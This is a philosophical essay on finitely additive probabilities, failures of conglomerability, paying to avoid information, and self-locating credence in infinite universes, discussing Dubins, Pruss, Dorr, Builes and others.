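Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the fair lottery chose the number. The agent values it at £50 and buys it from a trader for £49. The agent then reads the number, decides that the ticket is worth less than any fraction of a penny, and sells it back for 1p. The agent loses £48.99 whatever the number is and whichever lottery chose it. The trader makes this profit without knowing anything that the agent doesn't know.

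The problem extends beyond Dubins's example. *Conformal Prediction = Bayes?* cites a theorem by David Heath and William Sudderth showing that any failure of conglomerability exposes an agent to a sure loss from countably many bets, each favourable given the relevant cell. The paper applies this to conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives each forecast a range so that the ranges contain the truth at least, say, 90 per cent of the time. It argues that treating these ranges as beliefs to update over time would create the same vulnerability, and recommends using them only as a final check on a forecast.

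Schervish and colleagues' result on the size of the conflict limits how much the agent can lose on each ticket. In Dubins's example, half of the agent's probability comes from the fair lottery, so the guaranteed loss on a £100 ticket can't exceed £50.

An agent that looks ahead won't buy the ticket for £49 if it expects to sell it for 1p. But suppose it already owns the ticket, and the trader is about to show it the number and offer 1p for the ticket. It expects to accept, so it would pay £49 not to see the number, which lets it keep a ticket it values at £50. It would have been £49 better off if it had looked and kept the ticket, whatever the number was.

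### Paying not to look

The agent can also turn down information even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose it can buy the £100 ticket for £40, either before or after reading the ticket's number. If it buys without looking, the purchase is worth £10. If it looks first, it won't buy, whatever the number is, so the offer is worth nothing. The agent would therefore pay up to £10 not to look.

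This seems to contradict a well-known theorem. As Pedersen and Wheeler recount in *Dilation, Disintegrations, and Delayed Decisions*, Frank Ramsey had the idea in unpublished work and Savage proved it, but it is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who defended it in the 1960s. Good's theorem concerns an agent that must choose from a fixed set of acts and can first make a free observation. If the agent is certain that it will conditionalise on what it sees, keep the same preferences over consequences, and maximise expected utility, then observing first is at least as good as choosing immediately, and strictly better if the observation might change the choice in a way that matters.

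SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of lecture slides from a society for the study of imprecise probabilities, gives a short proof:

1. The expected utility of the act that now looks best equals the average of its expected utilities given each possible observation.
2. Given any observation, the act that then looks best is at least as good as the act that looked best before.
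3. So the average value of choosing after the observation is at least as high as the value of choosing now.

Step 1 fails in Dubins's example. Buying the ticket for £40 is worth £10 overall, but given any particular number its value is within an infinitesimal of −£40, and no average of these values could be £10. The real-valued probabilities of the individual numbers are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, which add up to only 1/2 because the sum leaves out the half that belongs to the fair lottery.

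Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld called the effect "reasoning to a foregone conclusion" in 1996. Their *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2008) examines when an agent would pay not to see free data, including when its probabilities are only finitely additive. Good's theorem holds for an expected utility maximiser if step 1 holds, and countable additivity guarantees step 1 for ordinary bounded payoffs.

The agent doesn't dislike all information about its number. With a display that shows exact numbers only up to 10, it buys the ticket if it sees "above 10", which raises its credence in the fair lottery to 1024/1025, and otherwise doesn't. The offer is now worth:

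P(above 10) × (£100 × 1024/1025 − £40) ≈ £29.98

This is £19.98 more than the offer is worth without seeing the display, so the agent would pay up to that much to see it. If the display shows exact numbers up to k, the offer is worth £30 − £20/2^k, which increases with k, but if the display shows every number exactly, the offer is worth nothing.

The same conflict arises with advice. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) discusses Frank Arntzenius's principle that we should follow the advice of a friend who has our initial beliefs and our values but more information. If such a friend looks at the number, they will advise the agent not to buy, but the agent will still prefer to buy. Before the friend looked, the agent already knew what the advice would be, so the agent learns nothing from hearing it. This partly excuses the agent, although the friend does know more than the agent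 does.

### Should the agent conditionalise?

In 2012 Pruss used Dubins's example to argue against infinitesimal probabilities. He objected that an agent that uses them to satisfy regularity can be far from certain of a hypothesis and yet know that it will become almost certain of that hypothesis whatever it observes.

This is a good reply to anyone who hoped that infinitesimals would make the fair lottery behave like a finite one. But real-valued probabilities for the fair lottery produce the same change of opinion, so it isn't a reason to prefer them. It is an objection to giving the fair lottery any credence.

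In his 2014 paper, Howson concluded instead that the example is no paradox, and that it shows we must reject conditionalisation as a general rule when probabilities are only finitely additive. He later gave the same reply to Pruss. If an agent knows that conditionalising would lower its credence in the fair lottery whatever it saw, but still keeps that credence at 1/2, it has in effect already rejected the rule.

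Howson's reply depends on separating the agent's conditional credences from its plans for learning. SIPTA makes this distinction using conditional bets. The price an agent sets for such a bet reflects its opinions when it makes the bet. Coherent prices don't commit the agent to any particular opinion after it learns that the condition is true, so conditionalisation is a further rule.

We can test the proposal with an agent that treats all the numbers above 10 alike, as in de Finetti's strategy. When it sees one, it adopts a credence of 1024/1025 in the fair lottery. The trader who sold it a ticket for £49 can now buy the ticket back for 1p only if the number is 10 or below, so the agent is no longer certain to lose money. It also has no reason to avoid looking, because its strategy makes the £40 offer worth £29.98.

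The lack of a best place to draw the line isn't much of a problem. With the £40 ticket, moving the line from 10 to 11 gains about a penny, and moving it from 20 to 21 gains about a thousandth of a penny.

The more serious problem is that another trader can exploit this agent. Howson thought that exploiting an agent that didn't conditionalise here would take infinitely many bets, but three are enough if the trader knows the agent's rule:

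1. Before the draw, the agent sells a £100 ticket on the fair lottery for 1p, with the sale called off unless the number is 11. It accepts because, given 11, it considers the fair lottery all but impossible.
2. Also before the draw, it pays 1p for a ticket that pays £50 if the number is 11. The probability of 11 is 1/4,096, so this ticket is worth about 1.2p.
3. If the number is 11, the agent buys a £100 ticket on the fair lottery for £99. It accepts because it now values the ticket at about £99.90.

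If the number isn't 11, the agent loses the penny it paid for the £50 ticket. If the number is 11, the two £100 tickets cancel out. The agent has received £50.01 and paid £99.01, so it loses £49. It loses money either way, even though each trade seemed favourable at the time.

This is the usual betting argument for conditionalising, and it works here because 11 has a positive real probability. The agent distinguishes 11 from the other numbers above 10 when it bets beforehand, but not when it forms its opinion afterwards. So an agent that gives up conditionalisation avoids a loss that requires an offer for every number, but becomes open to a smaller guaranteed loss that requires only three trades.

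In his last paper, which rejects the fair lottery, Howson points out that de Finetti explained a conditional credence as the credence you would give a hypothesis if you thought you would learn the condition and nothing else. That explanation makes it hard to keep the conditional credence but refuse to adopt it once you learn the condition, though de Finetti warned that the explanation was only a preliminary guide.

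### Binding itself to a plan

An agent could keep conditionalising but choose a complete plan in advance, by its overall expected utility, and carry it out. Buying the £49 ticket and keeping it whatever the number is worth £1, while buying it and always selling it for 1p loses £48.99 for sure, so the agent won't adopt the second plan. It also rejects the combination of three trades, which is certain to lose money.

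The agent no longer has a reason to avoid looking either. It can look and buy the £40 ticket anyway, which is just as good as buying it without looking. It can do better by leaving an instruction to buy the ticket only if the number is above 10.

But suppose the agent has to carry out the plan itself, and it sees the number 5,000. The plan requires it to pay £40 for a ticket it now considers worthless. Russell and Isaacs think that sticking to a plan in such a case amounts to giving up, because decision theory would then guide only the agent's choice of a plan. This is a good objection if the plan is only a resolution. It is weaker if the agent can have a machine carry out the plan, because arranging this is an ordinary decision that maximises the agent's expected utility.

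If the agent can't bind itself, each of its choices may be rational even though the sequence is bad. Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne said this about similar cases in 2004. In their view, the agent suffers because it can't control what it will do later, not because it reasons badly at any stage. Russell and Isaacs reply that the same defence would excuse an agent whose preferences conflicted in a finite partition. They are right, so someone who uses the defence needs another argument for agreement in finite partitions. Transitivity and independence provide one, since they guarantee that agreement without assumptions about later choices.

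### Is free information always worth having?

Pedersen and Wheeler accept that the agent in Dubins's example would turn down free information. They deny that this counts decisively against it, because they don't think Good's principle is a general requirement of rationality.

Their main comparison is with dilation, which can happen when an agent's opinions are represented by a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Suppose an agent knows very little about an event G, so that G's probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The agent will toss a fair coin that is independent of G. Let E be the event that the coin lands heads and G happens, or the coin lands tails and G doesn't happen. The probability of E is exactly 1/2, whatever the probability of G. But if the agent sees the coin land heads, E happens if and only if G does, so the probability of E could now be anything from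 0.1 to 0.9. The range is the same if the coin lands tails.

The agent can either pay 50 cents or take a bet that wins $1 if E happens and loses $1 if it doesn't. Suppose it chooses the act with the highest worst-case expected value. Before the toss, the bet's expected value is exactly zero, so the agent takes it. Whichever way the coin lands, seeing the result lowers the bet's worst-case expected value to −80 cents, and the agent pays the 50 cents instead, so it would rather not see the coin.

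Many theorists respond to this case by changing the decision rule and keeping the imprecise probabilities. Pedersen and Wheeler point out that some rules for imprecise probabilities respect Good's principle. By contrast, the standard response when conglomerability fails is to keep the rule of maximising expected utility and change the probabilities by imposing countable additivity. Pedersen and Wheeler ask what justifies treating the two cases differently.

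Good's principle has other exceptions. SIPTA describes an agent with a bet that pays 1 unit if a hypothesis is true. Looking at some irrelevant evidence would lower the hypothesis's probability from 0.75 to 0.6, because the decision to look affects whether the hypothesis is true, so the agent should not look. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that an agent that isn't certain it will conditionalise can also be rationally required to reject free information.

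These cases show that avoiding information can be rational, but none of them justifies the agent's refusal to look in Dubins's example. Reading the number doesn't affect which lottery produced it. The agent refuses because it is certain that it will conditionalise, not because it is worried about making a mistake. Its opinions are precise, unlike those in the dilation case, and it maximises expected utility throughout.

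Pedersen and Wheeler are right that we could change the decision rule instead of the probabilities, but a suitable rule is hard to find. In the dilation case, the agent can take the bet under a new rule that uses only its opinions after the toss. But in Dubins's example, an agent that has seen 5,000 no longer has any opinion that favours buying the ticket. The new rule would have to use the agent's earlier opinions, which leads back to choosing a plan and sticking to it.

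### The countable sure-thing principle

Russell and Isaacs treat the requirement of agreement within a partition as an extension of Savage's sure-thing principle. Their countable sure-thing principle covers partitions whose cells all have positive probability. If an agent finds B at least as good as A given every cell, it must find B at least as good overall. If it also strictly prefers B given some cell, it must strictly prefer B overall. Savage's principle is equivalent to the version for finite partitions.

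The agent in Dubins's example violates the countable version. Given any particular number, it would rather sell its ticket for 1p than keep it, but overall it would rather keep it. Russell and Isaacs show that an agent with countably additive probabilities can violate the principle too, if there is no limit to how much it values larger prizes.

Their example is a woman called Lin, who values every extra dollar equally, however many she has. She owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The ticket pays $2 if this happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possible number of tosses adds $1 to the expected value, and there are infinitely many of them, so the ticket is worth more to Lin than any finite amount of money. But whatever happens, it will pay only a finite amount.

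A stranger offers Lin $100 and a ticket for a separate St Petersburg gamble in exchange for her own ticket. Travelling to meet the stranger costs $50, but the trade would still leave her $50 ahead, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that the stranger's ticket has won $16. Her own ticket is worth more to her than $116, so she goes home without trading. She would have done the same whatever the stranger's ticket had won, and she is $50 worse off than if she had stayed at home.

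Lin's preferences conflict across two partitions, as they did for the bet on floors and room numbers. She prefers the stranger's ticket given any result for her own, and her own given any result for the stranger's. Planning ahead doesn't solve her problem. In another version, she foresees that she would make a bad trade after learning what her own ticket had won, so she pays $50 to avoid the meeting where she would learn it.

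The remedies for Lin and for the agent in Dubins's example are different. Russell and Isaacs show that the countable principle rules out any gamble that is better than all its possible outcomes. It also rules out an endless sequence of gambles in which each is at least twice as good as the one before, relative to some fixed baseline. The principle solves Lin's problem while still allowing some outcomes to be infinitely better than others. It doesn't help the agent with the £40 ticket, which can gain at most £60 and lose at most £40. Russell and Isaacs describe gambles by probabilities that add up to 1, so their framework excludes the fair lottery from the start.

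Anyone who thinks Lin is rational therefore can't call the other agent irrational just for violating the countable principle. Russell and Isaacs would draw the opposite lesson, because the usual arguments for the finite principle seem just as good when a question has infinitely many possible answers. Those arguments are that an agent shouldn't end up with a dominated strategy, pay to avoid information or reject expert advice. They add that such questions are common, since before we look out of a window, for example, we don't have a finite list of everything that might be outside.

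They argue persuasively that the harm is just as real in the infinite case. But the countable principle has a drawback that the finite one lacks. To satisfy it in Dubins's example, the agent has to give the fair lottery no positive real credence, since even a credence of one in a million produces a conflict. The agent would have to be practically certain, before seeing any evidence, that the fair lottery hadn't chosen the number.

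### Does it matter that the trader needs infinitely many offers?

De Finetti counted an agent's prices as incoherent only if finitely many bets could guarantee a loss. By this standard, the prices of the agent in Dubins's example are coherent. Suppose the agent buys the £100 ticket for £49 and agrees in advance to sell it for 1p if the number is k or below. For any k, the combined deal is worth slightly more than £1 to the agent, because the fair lottery is almost certain to produce a number above k. Only an agreement that covers every number guarantees the loss of £48.99.

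This is a good defence of refusing the complete agreement. An agent can accept every finite part of an agreement and still reject the whole, just as it can think its number is above 10, above 1,000 and above any other limit without thinking it is above all of them.

The defence is weaker when the trades happen one after another. The trader must be ready to make an offer whatever the number is, but makes only one offer. The agent buys a ticket, reads a number and sells the ticket, so it never has to evaluate an infinite package. An agent that pays £9 not to look makes a single payment.

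The trader does need an agent that can read any number, however long. A number chosen by the fair lottery is almost certain to have more than a million digits, or more than any other finite limit. An agent that reads the digits one at a time becomes more confident with each digit that the fair lottery chose the number, and changes its mind only when it reaches the end. If it has time for only a million digits, it will either finish and conclude that the coin lottery chose the number, or run out of time and conclude that the fair lottery did. Its possible observations then form a finite partition, so it has no reason to avoid looking, and the trader can't guarantee a profit.

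No real agent can read numbers of unlimited length, so the risk of exploitation gives it little practical reason to change its credences. For an idealised agent that can, the loss indicates that three practices are incompatible: giving the fair lottery some credence, conditionalising on the exact number, and choosing afresh after reading it. Giving up the first requires near certainty without evidence, and giving up the second exposes the agent to the three trades. If the agent can commit to its choices in advance, giving up the third does it the least harm.

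## What should an agent do when the rare hypothesis is about where or who it is?

The agent in Dubins's example could avoid the problem by giving no credence to the fair infinite lottery. This is harder if the universe contains infinitely many observers with the same evidence as the agent, because the agent's credences about which observer it is then match those for the lottery, even if no lottery takes place.

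### Infinitely many observers with the same evidence

Pruss (2013), in *The Measure Problem*, argues that observers with the same evidence must give equal probability to being any one of them. If there are two, one in room 1 and one in room 2, and their evidence justified one in having credence 2/3 that she was in room 1, it would justify the other in having the same credence about himself. They would then disagree about who was in room 1, despite having the same evidence. They agree only if each has credence 1/2. With infinitely many observers, the argument applies to every pair, so they all get the same probability, which must be zero or infinitesimal.

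This matters in cosmology because some theories imply that the universe is infinite. Infinitely many people with your memories may be about to roll a die, and infinitely many of them will roll a 1 while infinitely many won't. Your credence that you will roll a 1 is your credence that you are one of the people who will, so even ordinary predictions depend on probabilities over observers. These probabilities can't be countably additive. So if enough groups of observers have probabilities, there must be a conflict in some partition, by the theorem of Schervish and colleagues.

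Pruss illustrates the problem with a game that has the same structure as the bet on floors and room numbers. Two players each get a number from a fair infinite lottery, and the higher number wins. Whatever number you see, you become certain that you have lost. Suppose a side bet pays you $1 if the other player's number is higher and costs you $1,000 if yours is. Before you look, each player seems equally likely to win, so the side bet is worth −$499.50 to you. But you will accept it once you see your number, whatever it is. Like the agent in Dubins's example, you would therefore pay not to look, in this case almost $500.

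Pruss concludes that probabilities like these are unacceptable, and that in an infinite universe you can't say how likely you are to roll a 1. Science would then be impossible, so any scientific argument for an infinite universe would undermine itself.

This conclusion is too strong, because a conflict in some partition doesn't make every credence useless. Pruss grants that the paradoxical cases may never arise in physics, though he thinks that any measure of credence that leads to them must be wrong. But someone with no credence about the die couldn't choose between a £1 ticket on rolling a 1 and a £1 ticket on rolling anything else, which is a much worse problem than a conflict they will probably never face.

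### The Eternal Coin

In *The Eternal Coin*, Dorr imagines a fair coin that is tossed once a day, through an infinite past and an infinite future. You never get any evidence about the results. How confident should you be that it lands heads today, conditional on its having landed heads on every past day?

Dorr argues that the answer is 1, although 1/2 seems obvious. The case for 1/2 is that the tosses of a fair coin are independent, and David Lewis's Principal Principle requires your credence to match what you know about the chances. If you actually learned that the coin had always landed heads, you should suspect that it wasn't fair, but the question is about your credence on the assumption that it is.

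One of his arguments relies on indifference about which day it is. If the coin has landed heads on every past day, then either it always lands heads or there is a first tails day. If there is a first tails day, today could be that day, the day before it, two days before it, and so on without end. Your evidence doesn't favour any of these possibilities, so you should consider them equally likely. The coin lands tails today only if today is the first tails day, and the probability of that is at most 1/n for every n, so if it is a real number, it is zero.

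Someone who answers 1/2 must instead think that the first tails day has a 1/2 chance of being today, a 1/4 chance of being tomorrow, a 1/8 chance of being the day after, and so on. Dorr calls this a dramatic departure from indifference, though it is also exactly what we would expect from a fair coin.

The disagreement is another conflict across partitions. Suppose every day has a date. Given any date for today, today's toss is independent of the earlier ones, so tails has probability 1/2. Given any date for the first tails day, today could be that day or any of the infinitely many days before it, so tails today has probability zero. No overall credence in tails today agrees with both partitions.

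Indifference principles have a bad reputation, so Dorr also gives an argument that doesn't use one. Suppose you consider "heads on every future day" r times as likely as "heads on every past day", where r is positive and finite. Suppose also that, given either hypothesis, your credence in heads today is 1/2.

1. "Heads today and on every future day" is half as likely as "heads on every future day". It is therefore r/2 times as likely as "heads on every past day".
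2. "Heads today and on every past day" is half as likely as "heads on every past day". "Heads on every future day" is therefore 2r times as likely as "heads today and on every past day".
3. Tomorrow, you will describe the two hypotheses compared at the end of step 2 as "heads today and on every future day" and "heads on every past day". You will have learned nothing about the coin, so the ratio between them should still be 2r.
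4. But your evidence about the coin will be the same tomorrow as it is today. You should therefore give these two descriptions the same ratio tomorrow as you do today, which by step 1 is r/2.

No positive number r makes 2r equal to r/2, so the credences of 1/2 must be wrong. If your credence in heads today is instead a, given heads on every future day, and b, given heads on every past day, the ratios become r/b and ar. These are equal only if ab = 1. Neither credence can be more than 1, so both must be 1.

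Step 4 contains the symmetry premise, which requires your credences about the coin, expressed in terms of "today", to be the same every day. Without it, you could keep the answer 1/2, but the ratio would have to quadruple every day. Dorr finds this odd, because you would have to calculate today's credences from your memory of yesterday's, even though yesterday's weren't based on any special evidence.

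Myrvold agrees that it would be bizarre to treat today differently from tomorrow, but he thinks Dorr's answer is no less irrational. Today's toss is independent of the last n tosses for every n, so it ought to be independent of all of them. We can keep this independence by calculating probabilities from only the n days on either side of today and then letting n grow, which gives an answer of 1/2. But "heads on every past day" is then twice as likely as "heads today and on every future day", because it covers n tosses instead of n + 1. If we keep the same range of days, the ratio of their probabilities reverses tomorrow, so the method treats today as the centre of time.

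Myrvold also points out that Dorr's symmetry conflicts with countable additivity. Suppose the coin landed heads on every past day but will land tails at some point. By the same reasoning, you should be certain of heads today and on each later day, but also certain that tails will come. If someone offered you a daily bet that won £1 on heads and lost £1,000 on tails, you would take it every day until you lost. Myrvold would rather leave these conditional probabilities undefined, which preserves both symmetries. McCutcheon's *An Eternal Con* (2019) also criticises Dorr's arguments, but objects to part of Myrvold's reply.

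A defender of 1/2 could also represent your opinions with a set of probability functions, each of which gives 1/2. No single function has to treat every day alike, as long as the whole set does. The functions must disagree without limit about how the probability of "heads on every past day" compares with that of "heads today and on every future day". Dorr objects that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to make decisions with such a set. But for tickets with finite prizes on these two hypotheses, lacking that account would cost you at most an infinitesimal amount, because both hypotheses are rare.

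Dorr notes that his argument applies only if you are certain that nothing in your evidence distinguishes today from every other day, as would be the case if your part of the universe repeated itself daily for ever. Suppose instead that a gong rings only once in all of history, and you have just heard it. Tomorrow you will remember that it rang yesterday, so your evidence will be different and step 4 fails. Your credence in heads then depends on how the chances for the gong and the coin are related. If the chances for the coin are the same whichever day the gong rings, your credence should be 1/2. If the gong is equally likely to ring on any day of an endless run of heads, it should be 1. Dorr thinks the chances could be related in either way.

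### Infinitely many people toss a coin

In *A Paradox of Evidential Equivalence*, Builes imagines a room with infinitely many people, each of whom tosses a fair coin without looking at the result. You are one of them, and someone tells you that only finitely many coins landed heads. How confident should you be that your own coin landed heads?

If only finitely many coins in an infinite group landed heads, there is a good argument for having zero credence that yours did. If n coins landed heads in a group of n × m people, your credence should be 1/m. This shrinks to zero as the group grows with n fixed, and it would be strange for it to be higher in an infinite group than in a large finite one. The argument holds for every finite n, so you shouldn't need to know exactly how many coins landed heads.

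There is also a good argument for 1/2. Suppose you learned only that finitely many of the other people's coins landed heads. Your credence that your own coin landed heads should stay at 1/2, because the tosses are independent. But adding one coin can't turn finitely many heads into infinitely many, so "finitely many of the others landed heads" and "finitely many landed heads in total" are equivalent. Your credence should therefore also be 1/2 if you learn that finitely many landed heads in total.

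Builes doesn't choose between zero and 1/2. He considers treating the two pieces of evidence differently because only one is about your coin, but in the end he wants to keep the principle that equivalent evidence has equal force. He thinks every solution has a serious drawback, and that the paradox shows our intuitions about independence depend on what the evidence is about.

Dorr, Hawthorne and Isaacs, in *Solving a Paradox of Evidential Equivalence*, argue that if you should have any credence that your coin landed heads, it should be 1/2. They assume that your coin differs from the others in some way besides being yours, for example that it is a nickel and the others are all quarters. If the heads side of every quarter is painted green and the tails side blue, and the nickel is painted the other way round, then "finitely many quarters landed heads" is equivalent to "finitely many quarters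 landed green". A fair toss doesn't favour heads over green, so the nickel should be as likely to land green as heads. But it lands green exactly when it lands tails, so heads and tails each have probability 1/2.

This argument is convincing, and no similar argument supports zero. The limiting argument for zero assumes that your overall credence must agree with your credences given each possible number of heads. If we instead divide the possibilities by how many quarters landed heads, your credence that the nickel landed heads is 1/2 given each number. An agent with the fair lottery over rooms must already accept this kind of disagreement between partitions.

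Suppose each person can take a bet that wins $2 if their own coin landed heads and loses $1 if it landed tails. At a credence of 1/2 in heads, the bet is worth 50 cents, so everyone should accept. But if only 5 coins landed heads, any group of 1,000 people that includes all 5 winners loses $985 in total. As we count more people, the loss grows without limit. Builes argues for a credence of zero using the same bets, but with one person betting on every coin.

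Dorr and colleagues reply with a set of bets that creates the same problem for people with credence zero. The people are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and person n gets a bet that wins $2 if none of the first n coins landed heads and loses $1 otherwise. Someone who has credence zero in heads for each coin is certain of winning. But if coin 3 was the first to land heads, persons 1 and 2 win and everyone else loses.

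| Bet offered to person n | With credence 1/2 in each coin | With credence 0 in each coin | If everyone accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own coin landed heads | Accept | Refuse | Only finitely many win |
| None of the first n coins landed heads | Accept only if n = 1 | Accept | Only finitely many win, unless no coin landed heads |

We therefore can't infer the right credence from the group's losses. A person who cares only about their own money and can identify their coin by a fixed feature should take the $2 bet. So should any finite group that shares its winnings and fixes its membership in advance. For example, 20 such people expect to gain $10 between them. Only someone who could decide for the whole infinite group should make everyone refuse. Similarly, the trader in Dubins's example should refuse the infinite package of offers even though every finite part of it is worth accepting.

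The answer changes if something picks out your coin only after the tosses. Dorr and colleagues imagine that all the coins start as quarters and that, after the tosses, a demon turns one of them into a nickel at random. If only finitely many coins landed heads, the demon has no chance of picking one of them, so the credence that the nickel landed heads should be zero. If the demon picks the coin before the tosses, the credence should be 1/2. The credences differ because the chances at the time of the later event differ, even though the demon's choice and the tosses don't affect each other.

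If you can identify your coin only as "mine", the answer depends on whether you accept self-locating indifference. On one version, your credence that you have a feature should equal the proportion of people with your evidence who have it. That proportion is zero here, so you should refuse the $2 bet. Dorr and colleagues acknowledge that this conflicts with applying the Principal Principle to your own coin. They suggest restricting that principle to hypotheses that don't refer to "me" or "now", which is close to what Dorr proposed for the Eternal Coin.

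Pruss has a puzzle in which even a pair of people can lose. Infinitely many players each roll a die without seeing the result. On each of the next six days, the organisers send the players in pairs into rooms, each with a sealed chest. A player's name is in the chest only if the day's number matches their roll, and the organisers choose the pairs so that each chest contains exactly one name. They can do this because each day infinitely many rolls match and infinitely many don't. On day 1 you see Smith and Jones enter a room together. How likely is it that Smith's name is in the chest?

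Nothing distinguishes Smith from Jones, which suggests a credence of 1/2 that Smith's name is in the chest, but Smith's die had only a 1/6 chance of showing a 1, which suggests 1/6. If the players use 1/2, each would pay £1 every day for a ticket worth £3 if their name is in the chest, and after six days each has paid £6 and won £3. If they use 1/6, each player is protected from a sure loss, but each pair is not. Each player would sell a £1 ticket on their own name for 25p, so a trader who buys from both members of a pair pays 50p and is certain to collect £1.

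### Limits over growing regions

If the observers have definite locations, an agent could use those locations to decide how likely it is to be in each kind of place. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, start with a principle for finite populations. Before you consider any evidence, your credence that you have some feature should equal the share of all observers' combined lifetimes that belongs to observers with that feature. Suppose you and 20 friends have booked all the rooms in a 21-room hotel, and you remember that either 20 of the rooms are red or only one is. You pick a room at random and it is red. If you had considered both possibilities equally likely, your credence that 20 rooms are red should now be 20/21.

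For an infinite population, one suggestion is to calculate the proportion in larger and larger spheres around a point and take the limit. If everyone lives in a black or white house and the houses form an endless chessboard, the limit for each color is 1/2, which seems right.

Pruss objects that the arrangement of the observers shouldn't matter. Suppose an angel tells you that one of infinitely many red and blue balls contains your name, and that you will get a million dollars if that ball is blue. You can't improve your chances by putting the red balls in positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and the blue balls everywhere else. But your name was already in a particular ball before you arranged them. In the chessboard world, nothing settles who you are before the houses have their positions. So the example doesn't show that location is irrelevant there, but it doesn't show that distance is the right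 guide either.

You can't have a credence if you ignore how the houses are arranged. We could list the same houses in an order where every third one is black, or every tenth. If the order made no difference, the probability of being in a black house would have to be both 1/3 and 1/10. Pruss concludes that you shouldn't have a probability at all. Dorr and Arntzenius conclude that order does matter, and that simpler orders deserve more weight. An order in which every third house is black is less simple because it has to make longer and longer jumps across the board.

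Simplicity doesn't always favour one answer. In one of their examples, houses line an endless road. The houses are 100 metres apart west of a wall and 10 kilometres apart east of it. If we extend the sample by equal distances in both directions, the probability of living in the west is 100/101. If we extend it by equal numbers of houses, the probability is 1/2. They recommend a weighted average of the answers from the simple methods, with more weight on the simpler ones. With equal weights, a ticket that pays £100 if you live in the west would be worth about £75, compared with about £99 under the first method and £50 under the second.

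Cosmologists face a similar choice. In theories of eternal inflation, space keeps expanding at an enormous rate, and regions like ours keep forming within it. A cosmological measure is a rule for assigning probabilities to the features of observers in such a universe. One measure follows part of the universe forward in time and takes the limit as the time increases. New regions form so quickly that, under this measure, nearly all observers are in very young regions, where they form by chance in intense heat and die almost at once. In some versions of another measure, which treats the regions separately, nearly all observers are instead "Boltzmann brains", which form by chance in cold, empty space long after ordinary life has ended.

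The physicist Paul Steinhardt sees the need for a measure as a sign that inflation doesn't predict anything. Dorr and Arntzenius disagree, because evidence can count against a measure as well as a theory. Suppose two measures start with equal weight, and your ordinary evidence has a probability of one in a thousand under the first and one in a trillion under the second. After you update on that evidence, the second measure has a billionth of the weight of the first. Dorr and Arntzenius think our evidence counts heavily against a theory only if every simple measure makes that evidence extremely unlikely.

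This is a reasonable way to get usable predictions, and it avoids Pruss's sceptical conclusion, but it doesn't remove the conflict across partitions. A method that takes limits over regions that eventually include everyone gives each observer probability zero, so its probabilities aren't countably additive.

### Giving observers unequal credences

An agent could restore countable additivity by assigning a credence of 1/2 to being one observer, 1/4 to being the next, and so on. But it would have no evidence for favouring the first few, and Pruss's argument about the two rooms implies that it would disagree with others who had the same evidence.

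In *Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability*, Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues examine a less arbitrary way to assign unequal credences, which favours ordinary observers over those with massively misleading experiences. They set infinite populations aside, but the proposal is relevant because infinite universes may contain many Boltzmann brains with experiences like ours. If a universe contains 1,000 deceived observers with your evidence for every ordinary one, indifference gives you a credence of 1/1,001 that you are ordinary. You would have to conclude either that you are probably deceived or that the scientific theory predicting such a universe is wrong.

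They represent the bias with a discount factor that multiplies the probability of each deceived observer. With a factor of 1/10, your credence that you are ordinary is 1/101, so a mild bias hardly helps. You would need a factor of about 1/99,000 to be 99 per cent confident.

The bias also causes trouble with fair coins. Suppose an ordinary observer lives on Monday, and someone tosses a fair coin that night. If it lands heads, a deceived observer lives on Tuesday. If it lands tails, an ordinary one does. On Monday, your credence in heads should be 1/2, because the toss is still in the future. The two Monday possibilities must then have equal probability, and so must the two possibilities in the tails case. With a discount factor of 1/10, the four probabilities are in the following ratio:

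| | Monday | Tuesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Tails | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Before considering any evidence, you should therefore give heads a probability of only 1.1/3.1, or about 35 per cent, even though the coin is fair. Dogramaci and colleagues show that you can avoid this by giving some probability to your not existing. Here that probability would be 9/40, all of it in the heads world, so that heads and tails each have probability 1/2 before you take account of the fact that you exist.

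The drawback of this solution is that it makes your existence evidence for worlds with more observers. The rule gives each undeceived observer a probability of 1/N within its world, where N is the size of the largest population in any possible world. If N were infinite, your existence would have only infinitesimal probability in any finite world. Finding that you exist would then make you almost certain that the universe is infinite, which seems too easy a way to settle a question in cosmology.

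The discount also doesn't stop self-locating hypotheses from being rare. Suppose ordinary and deceived observers alternate along an endless line. With a discount factor of 1/10, taking the limit over longer and longer stretches of the line gives you a credence of 10/11 that you are ordinary. But your credence that you are any particular observer is still zero or infinitesimal.

### Infinitely many purposes for a simulation

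Someone who suspects that they live in a simulation might reason that its purpose could be any of infinitely many, so each has probability zero and none should affect what they do. The natural reply is that the purposes aren't equally plausible.

The reply is right. Infinitely many hypotheses can all have positive probabilities, as the numbers in the coin lottery do, and probability zero follows only if we have to treat infinitely many of them equally. We have grounds to treat observers with the same evidence equally, because they would otherwise disagree for no reason. That argument doesn't extend to the purposes of simulations, and a simulation run to study history is more plausible than one run to find out whether anybody will ever write down the number 48,611.

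Some families of purposes resemble the fair lottery. For every number n, a simulator might want to find out whether anyone will write down n, and we may have no reason to favour one large number over another. Each purpose in the family could then have probability zero while the whole family had a probability of, say, 1 per cent. We can also divide a plausible purpose, such as studying wars, into infinitely many purposes, such as studying wars that last exactly n days. This doesn't make it any less likely that the simulation is for studying wars.

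To decide whether to act, the agent needs the total probability of the simulators' possible purposes that favour the act and the total probability of those that count against it. Suppose the agent loses 1 unit by acting, gains 10 if the simulators would reward the act and loses another 10 if they would punish it. If these groups have probabilities of 20 and 5 per cent, the act is worth 2 − 0.5 − 1 = 0.5 units, so the agent should do it. If the two groups are equally likely, their effects cancel and the act is worth −1. The agent may have very little evidence about which group is more likely, but it would have the same problem if there were only two possible purposes.

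## What if the rare hypothesis is about the agent's own choices or goals?

A perfectly rational agent that knows how it makes decisions can be certain that it won't perform an act it considers worse. "I will perform that act" is then a rare hypothesis. This causes trouble if the agent has to suppose that the hypothesis is true to work out that the act is worse.

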